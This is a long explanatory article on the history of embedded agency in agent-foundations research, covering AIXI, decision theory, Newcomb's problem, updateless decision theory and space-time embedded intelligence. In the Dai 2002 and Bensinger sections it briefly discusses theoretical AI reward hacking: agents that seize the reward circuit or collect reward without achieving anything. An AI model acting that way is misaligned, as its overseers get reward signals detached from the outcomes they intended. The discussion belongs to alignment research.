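# Embedded agency: how agent-foundations researchers came to question the split between agent and world

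## What model of an agent did the field inherit?

Agent foundations is a line of theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers want a mathematical account of what an agent is and how it should reason. A central problem for them is how to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, which they call embedded agency. The formal theories the field inherited instead describe an agent that stands outside its world, receives signals from it and sends signals back. Researchers call such an agent dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

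The field grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It got its name in July 2016, when MIRI retitled the overview paper of its December 2014 research agenda to distinguish this work from a second agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The retitled paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers realistic world-models, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and how a reasoner can trust a more capable successor. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort to policy after concluding that alignment research was going too slowly, and it parted ways with its agent foundations researchers, according to its June 2024 newsletter.

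### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The most exact version of the dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI combines a method for making predictions with a rule for choosing actions.

The method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. It assumes that an unknown computer program is producing the data, and it considers every possible program. Each program's weight is the probability of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A program of $\ell$ bits therefore has weight $2^{-\ell}$, and each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far, then gives each possible continuation a probability in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that produce it. Hutter (2012), in *One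 Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus with the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits, and Ockham with the preference for simple ones.

This method guarantees a limit on how much worse the mixture can predict than any program in it. A predictor's loss is measured in bits of surprise, defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a program starts with weight $w$, the weighted mixture always gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that the program does. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits, which is the program's length. For a 20-bit program, the limit is 20 extra bits, however much data arrives. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the programs as experts whose advice the learner comes to trust, and the result as a kind of ideal machine learning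 algorithm.

AIXI adds actions and rewards. In each cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent lives for $m$ cycles and chooses as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

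The equation is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, and $U$ for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum is over every $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produces exactly the percepts under consideration, with each program weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to their left represent the agent taking the best action at each future cycle and averaging over what the environment may send back, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and its opponent's reply.

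For example, suppose two programs still fit the data, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the 3-bit program is the true environment and 0 if the 5-bit program is. Action B gives 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so AIXI takes A. With two cycles left, the agent also accounts for what it will learn. The rewards differ between the two programs, so either action reveals which one is true, and the agent can then take the better action. The expected total is now 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 if it starts with A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0 if it starts with B, so AIXI still takes A first.

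Every program $q$ in the sum takes actions as input and returns percepts as output. The rule that picks the actions is outside the sum, in the row of maxima, and no program on the list contains it. AIXI can therefore choose badly when an action damages that rule. Suppose the agent lives for three cycles and knows the reward for each action. Action A gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes it. Action B gives 2 on the first cycle and nothing afterwards, and it also rewires the agent's hardware so that every later output is B. The formula values B followed by A and A at 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and A three times at 3, so AIXI picks B. It receives only 2 in total, because after the rewiring it never outputs A again. AIXI knew the rewards but was wrong about its own next action, which the formula always assumes will be the best one available.

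A program can imitate the damage from outside by giving no reward after B, whatever actions it receives. An AIXI that gave such a program enough weight would avoid B. But the program represents the damage as a change in how the world responds, when in fact the agent can no longer choose its actions. The anvil problem, the charge that AIXI would not avoid an anvil falling on its own hardware, arises from this mismatch. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make the general point that an environment containing the agent may modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent's actions may differ from the ones it planned.

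Hutter's 2012 survey considers what AIXI might do with a body. He imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level, and asks whether it would drug itself, copy itself or improve itself. On self-improvement his answer is "likely yes", since improvement would bring more reward. But the formula doesn't allow for an improvement that changes the rule AIXI uses to choose its actions. Hutter leaves open whether AIXI could model its own algorithm.

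None of this matters in chess, because no move on the board can alter the program that chooses the moves, and the opponent sees only those moves. Everitt and colleagues observe that the dualistic assumption is accurate for chess, go and video games, and say this explains why it is so common in AI research. The model is also exact. Once someone has fixed the possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$, the agent's behaviour is fully determined. This makes it possible to prove theorems about the agent. Hutter reports that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, and that a variant of AIXI eventually earns as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start, though he concedes that some of the available notions of optimality are weaker than one would like. An approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW learned noughts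 and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. A measure of intelligence from the same theory won an award bearing the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI used to be called. Even Demski and Garrabrant, who use AIXI as a foil, say that it gives them the kind of understanding they would like to have of embedded agents.

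### Acts and states in decision theory

The standard theory of rational choice, which is older than AIXI, contains the same split. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) starts from states, consequences, and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a man offers to finish an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl, and he has three options.

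| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The value of an act $f$ is the average of its utilities $u$ over the states $s$, each weighted by its probability:

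$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

The weight $P(s)$ does not depend on the act $f$. Whether the egg is rotten does not depend on what the cook does with it, and Savage's theory needs this to hold in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes states as features of the world that the agent cannot control, and gives an example where this requirement is awkward. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking cannot define the states by how long she will live, though that would be the natural choice, because smoking shortens life. She has to use something else, such as how her body tends to react to smoke.

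AIXI closely resembles Savage's model. A program $q$ corresponds to a state, a plan of action corresponds to an act, and the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ does not depend on the plan. Savage even considered a single decision that would settle a whole life in advance, which is the kind of decision AIXI makes. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to demand this of people, who can't plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He fell back on small worlds tailored to the problem at hand, but could give no precise rule for selecting them. He also considered the largest possible world, the complete past, present and future of the universe, and objected that it was too vague. Such a world also leaves no act to choose, because it already includes what the cook does with the egg.

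Newcomb's problem shows what happens when the independence fails. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to wide attention in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

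If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more in each, so by the principle of dominance it looks better whatever the probabilities are. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle reasonably objected that this argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the actions, which they are not. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect 990,000 dollars and people who take both can expect 11,000.

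The states could instead be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". These may well be independent of the choice, and Savage's formula then favours one box, with an expected payoff of 990,000 against 11,000 for two. The formula therefore favours different choices depending on how the states are defined, and it provides no way to choose between the definitions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's set-up cannot properly formalise the problem, because it requires a probability for each outcome under each act but does not determine those probabilities. Causal decision theory uses the probabilities that would result from intervening on the act, which favours taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory uses the probabilities conditional on the act, which favours taking one. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured both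 boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one.

The problem bears on the question of agent and world because information about the agent has reached the world by a route other than its action. Who is right matters little here. The predictor need not be very accurate. With these sums of money, the two kinds of expectation favour different choices once its accuracy passes 50.05 per cent. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of employers who judge whether a worker is trustworthy and predictors that can read an AI's source code.

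By the time of Nozick's essay there was already a theory without Savage's division. Richard Jeffrey published it in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that the wish to handle states that depend on acts was its original motive. Jeffrey's own later account, the chapter *Decision*, describes an option as a proposition that the agent can make true. "I take one box" is then a proposition like "it will rain tomorrow", and the agent can have beliefs about both. The desirability of a proposition $A$ is the average over the ways $A_i$ in which it might come true:

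$$\mathrm{Des}(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Des}(A_i)\,P(A_i \mid A)$$

Jeffrey's theory makes the probabilities conditional on the act, so it doesn't require states that are independent of the act. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of *Rational Decision and Causality* recounts that Nozick accordingly framed Newcomb's problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance.

Jeffrey's theory puts a person's choices and the states of nature in a single space of possibilities, which he called "a naturalistic view of the decision-maker". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a weakness, since the agent seems to view her own options from a third-person perspective. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong forum post, treats it as an advantage for anyone who wants to model an agent as part of the physical world. The post also objects that Savage's agent must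 rank every function from states to consequences, including acts that nobody could perform, such as a walk that leaves the walker soaked whether or not it rains.

Jeffrey kept some of the division between agent and world. His agent has beliefs about its own choices but, while deliberating, still treats them as under its control. He came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all, because it supplies too much information. Suppose that, given either the agent's choice or the contents of the opaque box, the other matches it with 99 per cent probability. Bayes' rule then fixes the probability of taking one box at exactly one half, before the agent has begun to deliberate. Jeffrey held that in a real decision the probability of the act must be free to change, and that the agent treats it as an input on which everything else depends.

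### The ingredients of the dualism

The dualism therefore contains several assumptions, and a theory can drop one and keep the rest. There are four that matter here.

The model assumes *fixed channels* between agent and world: the agent affects the world only through its actions, the world affects the agent only through percepts, and the world contains no other information about the agent. Newcomb's predictor violates this assumption. So does a copy of the agent elsewhere in the world, because it runs the same code and makes the same choice, and that choice then affects the world in two places. Demski and Garrabrant note that any world sufficiently larger than the agent might contain such copies.

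AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program computes AIXI. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but can't detect that it has settled. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than anything it has to think about, while an embedded agent cannot hold even one complete model of its world. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run, since they are happy to study models that nobody would run.

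The model assumes that the agent's way of reasoning cannot change. The agent chooses by the same rule in every cycle, whatever happens in the environment, and has no parts that could break, improve or work against one another. The case of the rewired hardware depended only on this assumption, because the payments were known and the environment was simple.

*Realisability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, with a probability above zero. Solomonoff's bound on prediction doesn't need this assumption, because it compares the learner with other predictors rather than with the truth. According to Demski and Garrabrant, however, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realisability, and without it a learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin,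 a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 40 per cent chance, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander without limit, and at times the learner will be almost certain of one of the two false hypotheses.

Some of these assumptions can hold without the others. A chess program has fixed channels and nothing on the board can change it, but it is far too small to hold the whole game. In AIXI, the assumptions depend on each other. If the environment contains a second AIXI, that environment is not computable, so it is not among the first one's hypotheses and realisability fails. The first AIXI's own choices are also uncomputable. They don't make realisability fail, but only because they enter the environment as inputs through a fixed channel, so no hypothesis has to predict them.

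## Who noticed that the agent stood outside its world, and when?

In February 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, was arguing with Ben Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. Goertzel was building an AI called Novamente and expected to learn how to make it moral by raising it. Yudkowsky thought that builders needed a theory first, and he used AIXI to test whether they had one. AIXI is completely specified, so nobody can defend it by saying that a later version will behave better. He told the list that some physically possible problems are easy for people but impossible for AIXI even in principle, and he promised to give an example.

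### The challenge of 2003

The example was aimed at AIXI-tl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXI-tl considers only decision programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and it picks the best of them by searching for proofs. Yudkowsky required the challenge to be intuitively fair, physically realisable and similar to situations that matter in real life, with success decided by reward alone. A human whose thinking fitted within the same limits $t$ and $l$ also had to be able to win.

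Shane Legg, who later built a measure of intelligence on Hutter's theory, guessed that the challenge would involve Gödel's theorem. An examiner might show AIXI-tl a series of mathematical statements, some of them true but unprovable in the relevant system, and reward it for each correct verdict. Yudkowsky rejected the guess. He argued that people believe such a statement only because they trust the system to be consistent, and they trust it because nobody has found a contradiction so far. AIXI-tl can also reason by induction in this way. After losing reward on a few of these statements, it would learn the examiner's rule, and he expected it to beat humans at the game by a wide margin.

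Later readers summarised the real challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which AIXI-tl plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A person facing an exact copy can reason that the copy will reach the same decision, so the only possible payoffs are 2 and 1. AIXI-tl cannot reason this way because it treats the other player as part of the environment. If that player cooperates with probability $p$ whatever AIXI-tl does, then defecting has an expected payoff of $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ and cooperating has an expected payoff of $2p$. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every $p$, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

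AIXI-tl also cannot work out what the copy will do by running it, because its candidate programs take at most $t$ steps per cycle and running AIXI-tl takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$.

The claim that AIXI fails "in principle" is a little too strong. In one very short program, the other player always makes the same move as AIXI, and nothing in Hutter's formula excludes that program. Suppose AIXI gives it a weight of $w$ and spreads the rest over programs in which the other player's move is already fixed. Cooperating gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the others, so AIXI cooperates once $w$ exceeds one half. Playing enough rounds against a copy might well raise $w$ above that threshold. AIXI would then cooperate for an odd reason, having learned to treat the copy as a machine that responds to its moves. The human player can cooperate without practice rounds because she knows what she is and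 what the copy is.

Yudkowsky said that he saw the flaw as soon as he read the definition of the agent. He traced it to what he called Golden correlations, a term he had explained to only two other people. In dualistic terms, he had found a case where a copy of the agent breaks the assumption of fixed channels. The argument holds even if the agent's hardware cannot break.

Ten months before those posts, another member of this circle, Wei Dai, had already criticized AIXI, after Hutter advertised the theory on another mailing list. Dai's reply, *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), described the model as two computers that send each other messages, one of them the intelligent being and the other the environment. This describes the dualism clearly, but Dai didn't object to it. He objected to the rewards, which come from the environment's program. He argued that unless the part of that program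 that judges the agent is as clever as the agent, the agent will find ways to get rewards without achieving anything, much as drug users do. Dai wanted goals that refer to the internal state of the environment, because people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die. He thought this would be very difficult, since there was hardly any theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

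### Reflectivity in Gödel machines

By October 2004 Yudkowsky and Dai were discussing a different design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This program may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof checker, once it has proved that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Yudkowsky suspected that rewriting the proof checker was a special case, and suggested isolating it from the rest. Dai thought that a careful choice of axioms would be enough, since the machine could then replace its checker only after proving that the new one accepted exactly the same proofs, but faster.

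Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, asked how anyone would write the axioms a machine would need to approve a shortcut. Some shortcuts can be proved safe. Alpha-beta search, a standard method in chess programs, skips lines of play that cannot affect the result, so it provably chooses the same move as a full search. But most useful shortcuts work only some of the time. To approve one of those, the machine would have to prove that something is probably true, from axioms about probability, utility and its environment, and Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for doing so. The machine would also have to prove things about the value of its own theorem prover, where he expected Gödel's limits on self-reference to matter. As far as he knew, these problems were unsolved, and perhaps nobody had considered them.

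This was progress on a different assumption from the one he attacked in 2003. AIXI's way of choosing can never change, while a Gödel machine has to reason about its own code. But the machine makes all the changes itself, and nothing in the 2004 exchange deals with a world that rewrites the agent.

### The decision as a logical fact

Dai's next contribution was *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted in August 2009 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded that year. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and it rests on the idea that logical facts have physical consequences. In a comment under Bensinger's *Solomonoff Cartesianism* (2014), a LessWrong post about the faults of AIXI, a defender of UDT illustrated this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who knows the theorem can predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one,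 whatever the computer is made of and wherever it is. A decision algorithm's output on a given input is also a logical fact, so it has consequences wherever something runs the algorithm.

The agent can therefore ask what the world would be like if its algorithm gave one output or another. Let $A$ be the algorithm, $\pi$ a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, and $w$ a complete world described as a program. The agent chooses

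$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\,U(w \mid A = \pi)$$

where $U(w \mid A = \pi)$ is the value of the way $w$ turns out on the supposition that $A$ follows $\pi$. In Dai's original version the agent chose an output only for the input in front of it; the choice of a whole policy was a revision.

In the game against a copy, the world program runs $A$ in two places. Supposing that $A$ cooperates means both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while supposing that it defects means both defect, for a payoff of 1. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs $A$ to make its guess and the agent runs $A$ to choose, so with a perfect predictor the agent gets a million dollars for taking one box and a thousand for taking both. UDT needs no special rule for copies or predictors. AIXI's formula puts the agent's actions into the environment at a single point, whereas UDT finds every point where the decision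 occurs and treats them all alike.

UDT also met Dai's 2002 request. The agent has preferences about how the world programs run, including those in which nothing runs $A$ any more, and it has no reward signal to capture.

UDT was still incomplete. $A$ gives one definite output, so every supposition about that output except one contradicts the facts of logic, and UDT needs an account of what follows from such a false supposition. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that UDT assumes a "math intuition module" that nobody has. He also asked how the agent would recognise the processes in a universe that amount to itself, how it could think about a universe too big to simulate atom by atom, and how it would modify itself given that it is made of parts. He granted that UDT might answer one aspect of the larger problem, but he and UDT's defenders could not agree on whether it still relies on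 a boundary between agent and world.

For several years this material stayed on mailing lists and forums. In early 2011, LessWrong readers looked for Yudkowsky's detailed critique of AIXI and found only the 2003 thread. One of them said that the flaws were perhaps obvious to most people there by then, but that somebody should still write them down.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

The earliest formal theory of an agent inside its world, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), came from the research tradition that had produced AIXI. Mark Ring was at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter had developed AIXI, and Laurent Orseau, of AgroParisTech in Paris, was soon writing papers with Hutter. The paper cites nothing by Yudkowsky or Dai.

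Orseau and Ring began with two existing definitions of intelligence. Legg had used AIXI to define a score for any agent. The score is the reward the agent can expect over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, but an actual agent built to that definition would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, instead picks out the program that performs best on a particular computer, and a program that hasn't produced an action in time gets a default one. Orseau and Ring merged the two definitions and let the program rewrite itself. At each step it outputs an action and its own next version, within limits on time and memory. The agent is realistic only in having these limits, because the environment still cannot read or change the memory that holds it.

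Orseau and Ring removed that protection in two stages. In *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory lie in the environment. The current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$, and the environment decides what the successor $\pi_{t+1}$ will actually be. Leaving out the history, on which every term also depends, the value of a program is

$$V(\pi_t) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi'_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t u_t + V(\pi_{t+1})\bigr]$$

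Here $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the program makes a given proposal, and $\rho$ is the probability that the environment then produces a given successor. The utility at that step is $u_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of that step relative to others. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read any part of the agent's memory and write anything there, including what would otherwise be an observation.

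This fixes the rewired-hardware case, where AIXI chose action B because it assumed it could go back to A afterwards. Under the new formula's $\rho$, the agent's program becomes "always output B" after B, and that program has value zero. A program that opens with B is worth 2 over three cycles and one that always plays A is worth 3, so the formula selects the one that always plays A.

Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent. For any agent, there is an environment that reads the code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Yudkowsky's demand for a fair challenge was presumably meant to rule out worlds like this one. Such worlds cannot arise in the dualistic model, because there the environment responds only to the agent's actions.

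One piece of the old picture survives space embedding. Something outside the world still runs the agent's program, instantly and with unlimited power. *Space-time embedding* removes this as well, and makes the environment compute the agent. The probability that the program makes a proposal and the probability that the environment responds to it merge into a single $\rho$, and the definition becomes shorter than the ones it replaces:

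$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

In this formula, $\pi_1$ is the initial content of a block of memory, at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is the block's content at time $t$. $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content, given everything the block has contained so far. The utility $u$ depends on the whole history. The formula includes no limit on computing time because the world determines how much computing gets done.

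Orseau and Ring illustrate their definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The programmers fill in a small square of cells and know little about the cells around it. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the square, its "heart", remains intact, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose that three steps count equally. If a bare heart has a 0.5 chance of surviving each step, it is worth (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.29. If a heart surrounded by cells that deflect gliders has a 0.9 chance, it is worth (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. The best square of cells might learn about gliders and react to them in sophisticated ways, but the definition doesn't require that, and the utility function need not be written anywhere inside the square.

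Orseau and Ring's equation contains only one maximization, whereas AIXI's contains one for every cycle, each representing a new choice by the agent. The single choice comes before the world starts running. Orseau and Ring accept that whoever writes the initial program therefore makes the only genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the world's initial conditions ultimately generate the agent.

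The theory also gives less than it seems to, because it ranks programs from outside, given $\rho$, and does not specify how a program inside the world should think. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this in the case of self-reference. An embedded agent affects the world even by calculating the effects of its actions, which looks like a serious puzzle. Their framework "circumvents this issue entirely" by picking the program with the highest value, however that program copes. They also admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, that is, into the universe. AIXI contains a method for learning about an unknown environment, whereas in the embedded definition the search for $\pi^*$ would have to find a good one.

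Embedding the agent in space and time let Orseau and Ring ask questions that had made no sense before. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its owners will give it better code next year. A Gödel machine can do so only through a special arrangement in which outsiders submit new code together with a proof. A space-time embedded agent may predict such a change as it would any other event. Embedding also raises the question of where the agent ends, because after the first step its boundary may blur or vanish, and its heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring asked what an agent is and what it means for one to live and die, but left these questions open.

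In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that many people, particularly those who work with robots, know perfectly well that the real world is not dualist. In that sense, he considered the basic step "an obvious thing to do", especially since nobody seemed to have done it. The ordinary framework is useful because it avoids real-life complications, and he thought it quite safe for any agent whose brain nothing can damage, drug or age. But he expected future AGIs to face a gigantic number of attempts to modify their code.

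He had also heard the complaint that the framework was too general, because it can start from any block of bits and so loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that a framework of inputs and outputs also allows for stones, which would ignore every input and always output the same value. He added that the real world is not neatly divided, since an AGI that can copy itself and spread over many machines may not be identifiable as a single thing. This is a fair defence of the framework as a description, but a weaker one of it as a guide to building anything. The 2012 paper concedes that for narrow AI the approach might count as a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of action and observation that engineers reason about.

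### Cartesianism gets its name

MIRI thus knew of Orseau and Ring's work by 2013. MIRI's own thinking reached a wider audience over the following months, through a series of LessWrong posts that Rob Bensinger wrote to bring forum readers and newcomers to MIRI's workshops up to date. Bensinger said many people already knew the problems and had made progress on them, but the first steps were scattered across blog comments, private emails and wiki pages. A critic in the comments thought AIXI's faults were so obvious that anyone who needed more than a few paragraphs to see them was unlikely to be much help.

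The name "Cartesianism" comes from Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, dated 18 February. He used it both for theorists' habit of drawing a sharp line between agent and environment to simplify the mathematics, and for a machine's belief that its own computations are not located anywhere in the world. Bensinger considered the habit harmless in itself, but saw a problem in building a machine that assumes this division. Such a machine would not understand the dangers or benefits of changing itself.

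*Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the follow-up, blamed AIXI's method of prediction. Earlier critics had mostly objected to how AIXI chooses or how it gets its rewards. Bensinger argued that Solomonoff induction, which many considered the ideal way to learn from data, was the wrong ideal for a physical reasoner, even one with unlimited computing power. He described three symptoms. AIXI would not take its own destruction into account, which is the anvil problem. It would care only about its reward signal, and so would seize the circuit that registers rewards. And it would fail to improve itself intelligently, because it could not see that better hardware would improve its thinking.

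Some of these symptoms are better evidence of Cartesianism than others. Bensinger conceded that seizing the reward circuit is no mistake by AIXI's own standards, and that being Cartesian is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. This is really the problem that Dai had raised in 2002. Trouble with self-improvement is stronger evidence. An AIXI-tl with an outward-facing camera could discover the camera and the computer attached to it from its shadow, a mirror, or a filing cabinet full of its own specifications. Eventually it might know that computer in great detail. But AIXI-tl is longer than the $l$ bits it allows its hypotheses, so it could never represent the whole of itself. More importantly, it would not recognize the computer as the thing doing the reasoning.

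As a remedy, Bensinger proposed the *bridge hypothesis*, which links physical states of the world to the agent's own experiences or data. Consider a robot whose camera writes to a particular register in its memory. A physical hypothesis describes the room, the robot and the chip inside it. A bridge hypothesis adds that the data the robot reasons from are the contents of that register. Under a rival bridge hypothesis, the data come from that register until a technician fits a new sensor, and from a different one afterwards. Solomonoff's method has no such alternatives, since it always takes the agent's next datum to be whatever the environment's program prints next. Yudkowsky gave the new sensor as an example in the comments, and imagined an AI that could decide to treat any event in its memory as an observation.

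One of Solomonoff's programs can already simulate a physical world and then print the contents of one register in it. If the physics takes 200 bits and the instruction to read the register takes 20, the program has a weight of $2^{-220}$. Splitting it into a physical part and a bridge changes neither its weight nor its predictions. But Bensinger wanted the bridge to reduce the agent's computations, as well as its data, to physical processes. Such an agent would expect a flat battery to stop its thinking, while an agent with the best possible program for its camera data would expect only the picture to change.

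He used the term *naturalized induction* for the general task of replacing Solomonoff induction with a way of learning for a reasoner that is a physical part of its world. The agent would need a prior over simple physical universes and simple bridges between those universes and itself. It would also have to avoid the opposite mistake, which he illustrated with TALE-SPIN, an early story-writing program. A reasoner that makes this mistake tastes something sweet and concludes that sweetness is an objective property of things.

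Bensinger acknowledged that his post gave none of the mathematics for this and called it a first statement of the problem. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had placed so much under the heading that solving naturalized induction would get people most of the way to building an AGI. Bensinger replied that it meant giving an AGI a reasonable epistemology, informed by the fact that AGIs are physical processes like any others, which is still very broad. A later LessWrong post, *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, was more concrete and came closer to what Yudkowsky had promised in 2003. It described a game that a physically embodied AIXI-tl loses because it assumes that it is separate from its environment.

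### From posts to a research programme

The two lines of work met in 2014, when MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares presented *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* at that year's AGI conference. The title uses Orseau and Ring's term "space-time embedded intelligence". Fallenstein and Soares agreed that an agent inside its environment fit the real world better than the traditional model. They then asked how such an agent should reason about its future versions if it regards them as an ordinary part of the environment, a question the 2012 definition had left unaddressed.

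They studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and found that a simple design fails in one of two ways. The first is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. Each day it may press the button or leave it to its successor, and it leaves it whenever it can prove that the button will still get pressed. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent follows the same rule, and so will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. If today's agent trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

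The problem is that each agent trusts a proof that relies on the next agent's proof, without end. Ordinary logic prevents this, but it also rules out trust that would be safe. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a particular statement is true whenever the system proves it, then the system can already prove that statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that reasons with such a system cannot in general trust the proofs of a successor that uses the same one, and may have to reject even an obviously safe rewrite of itself. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2004 that Gödel's limits would affect a machine that reasons about its own theorem prover. Fallenstein and Soares had only partial solutions, but they argued that the difficulty would also affect agents that do not work by formal proof.

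Soares returned to learning and action in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a 2015 MIRI technical report. Realistic world-models were by then a heading in MIRI's research agenda, and the report tried to state what a solution would have to do. One problem is naturalized induction, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. The other is interaction, in which the agent must learn to achieve complex goals in that universe.

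For comparison, Soares went back to Solomonoff's and Hutter's corresponding problems, which are easy to state. In Solomonoff's, somebody picks a program, reveals its output one bit at a time, and scores the predictor on how much probability it gave to each bit that appeared. The predictor can be any procedure, because it sits outside the program and cannot affect it. When the program that produces the data must also run the predictor, the environment and the predictor can no longer be chosen separately, and it is unclear what should count as the same predictor in two different universes. Twelve years after Yudkowsky's challenge, MIRI's researchers were still looking for an exact statement of the problem.

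## Does AIXI really fail once it is part of the world?

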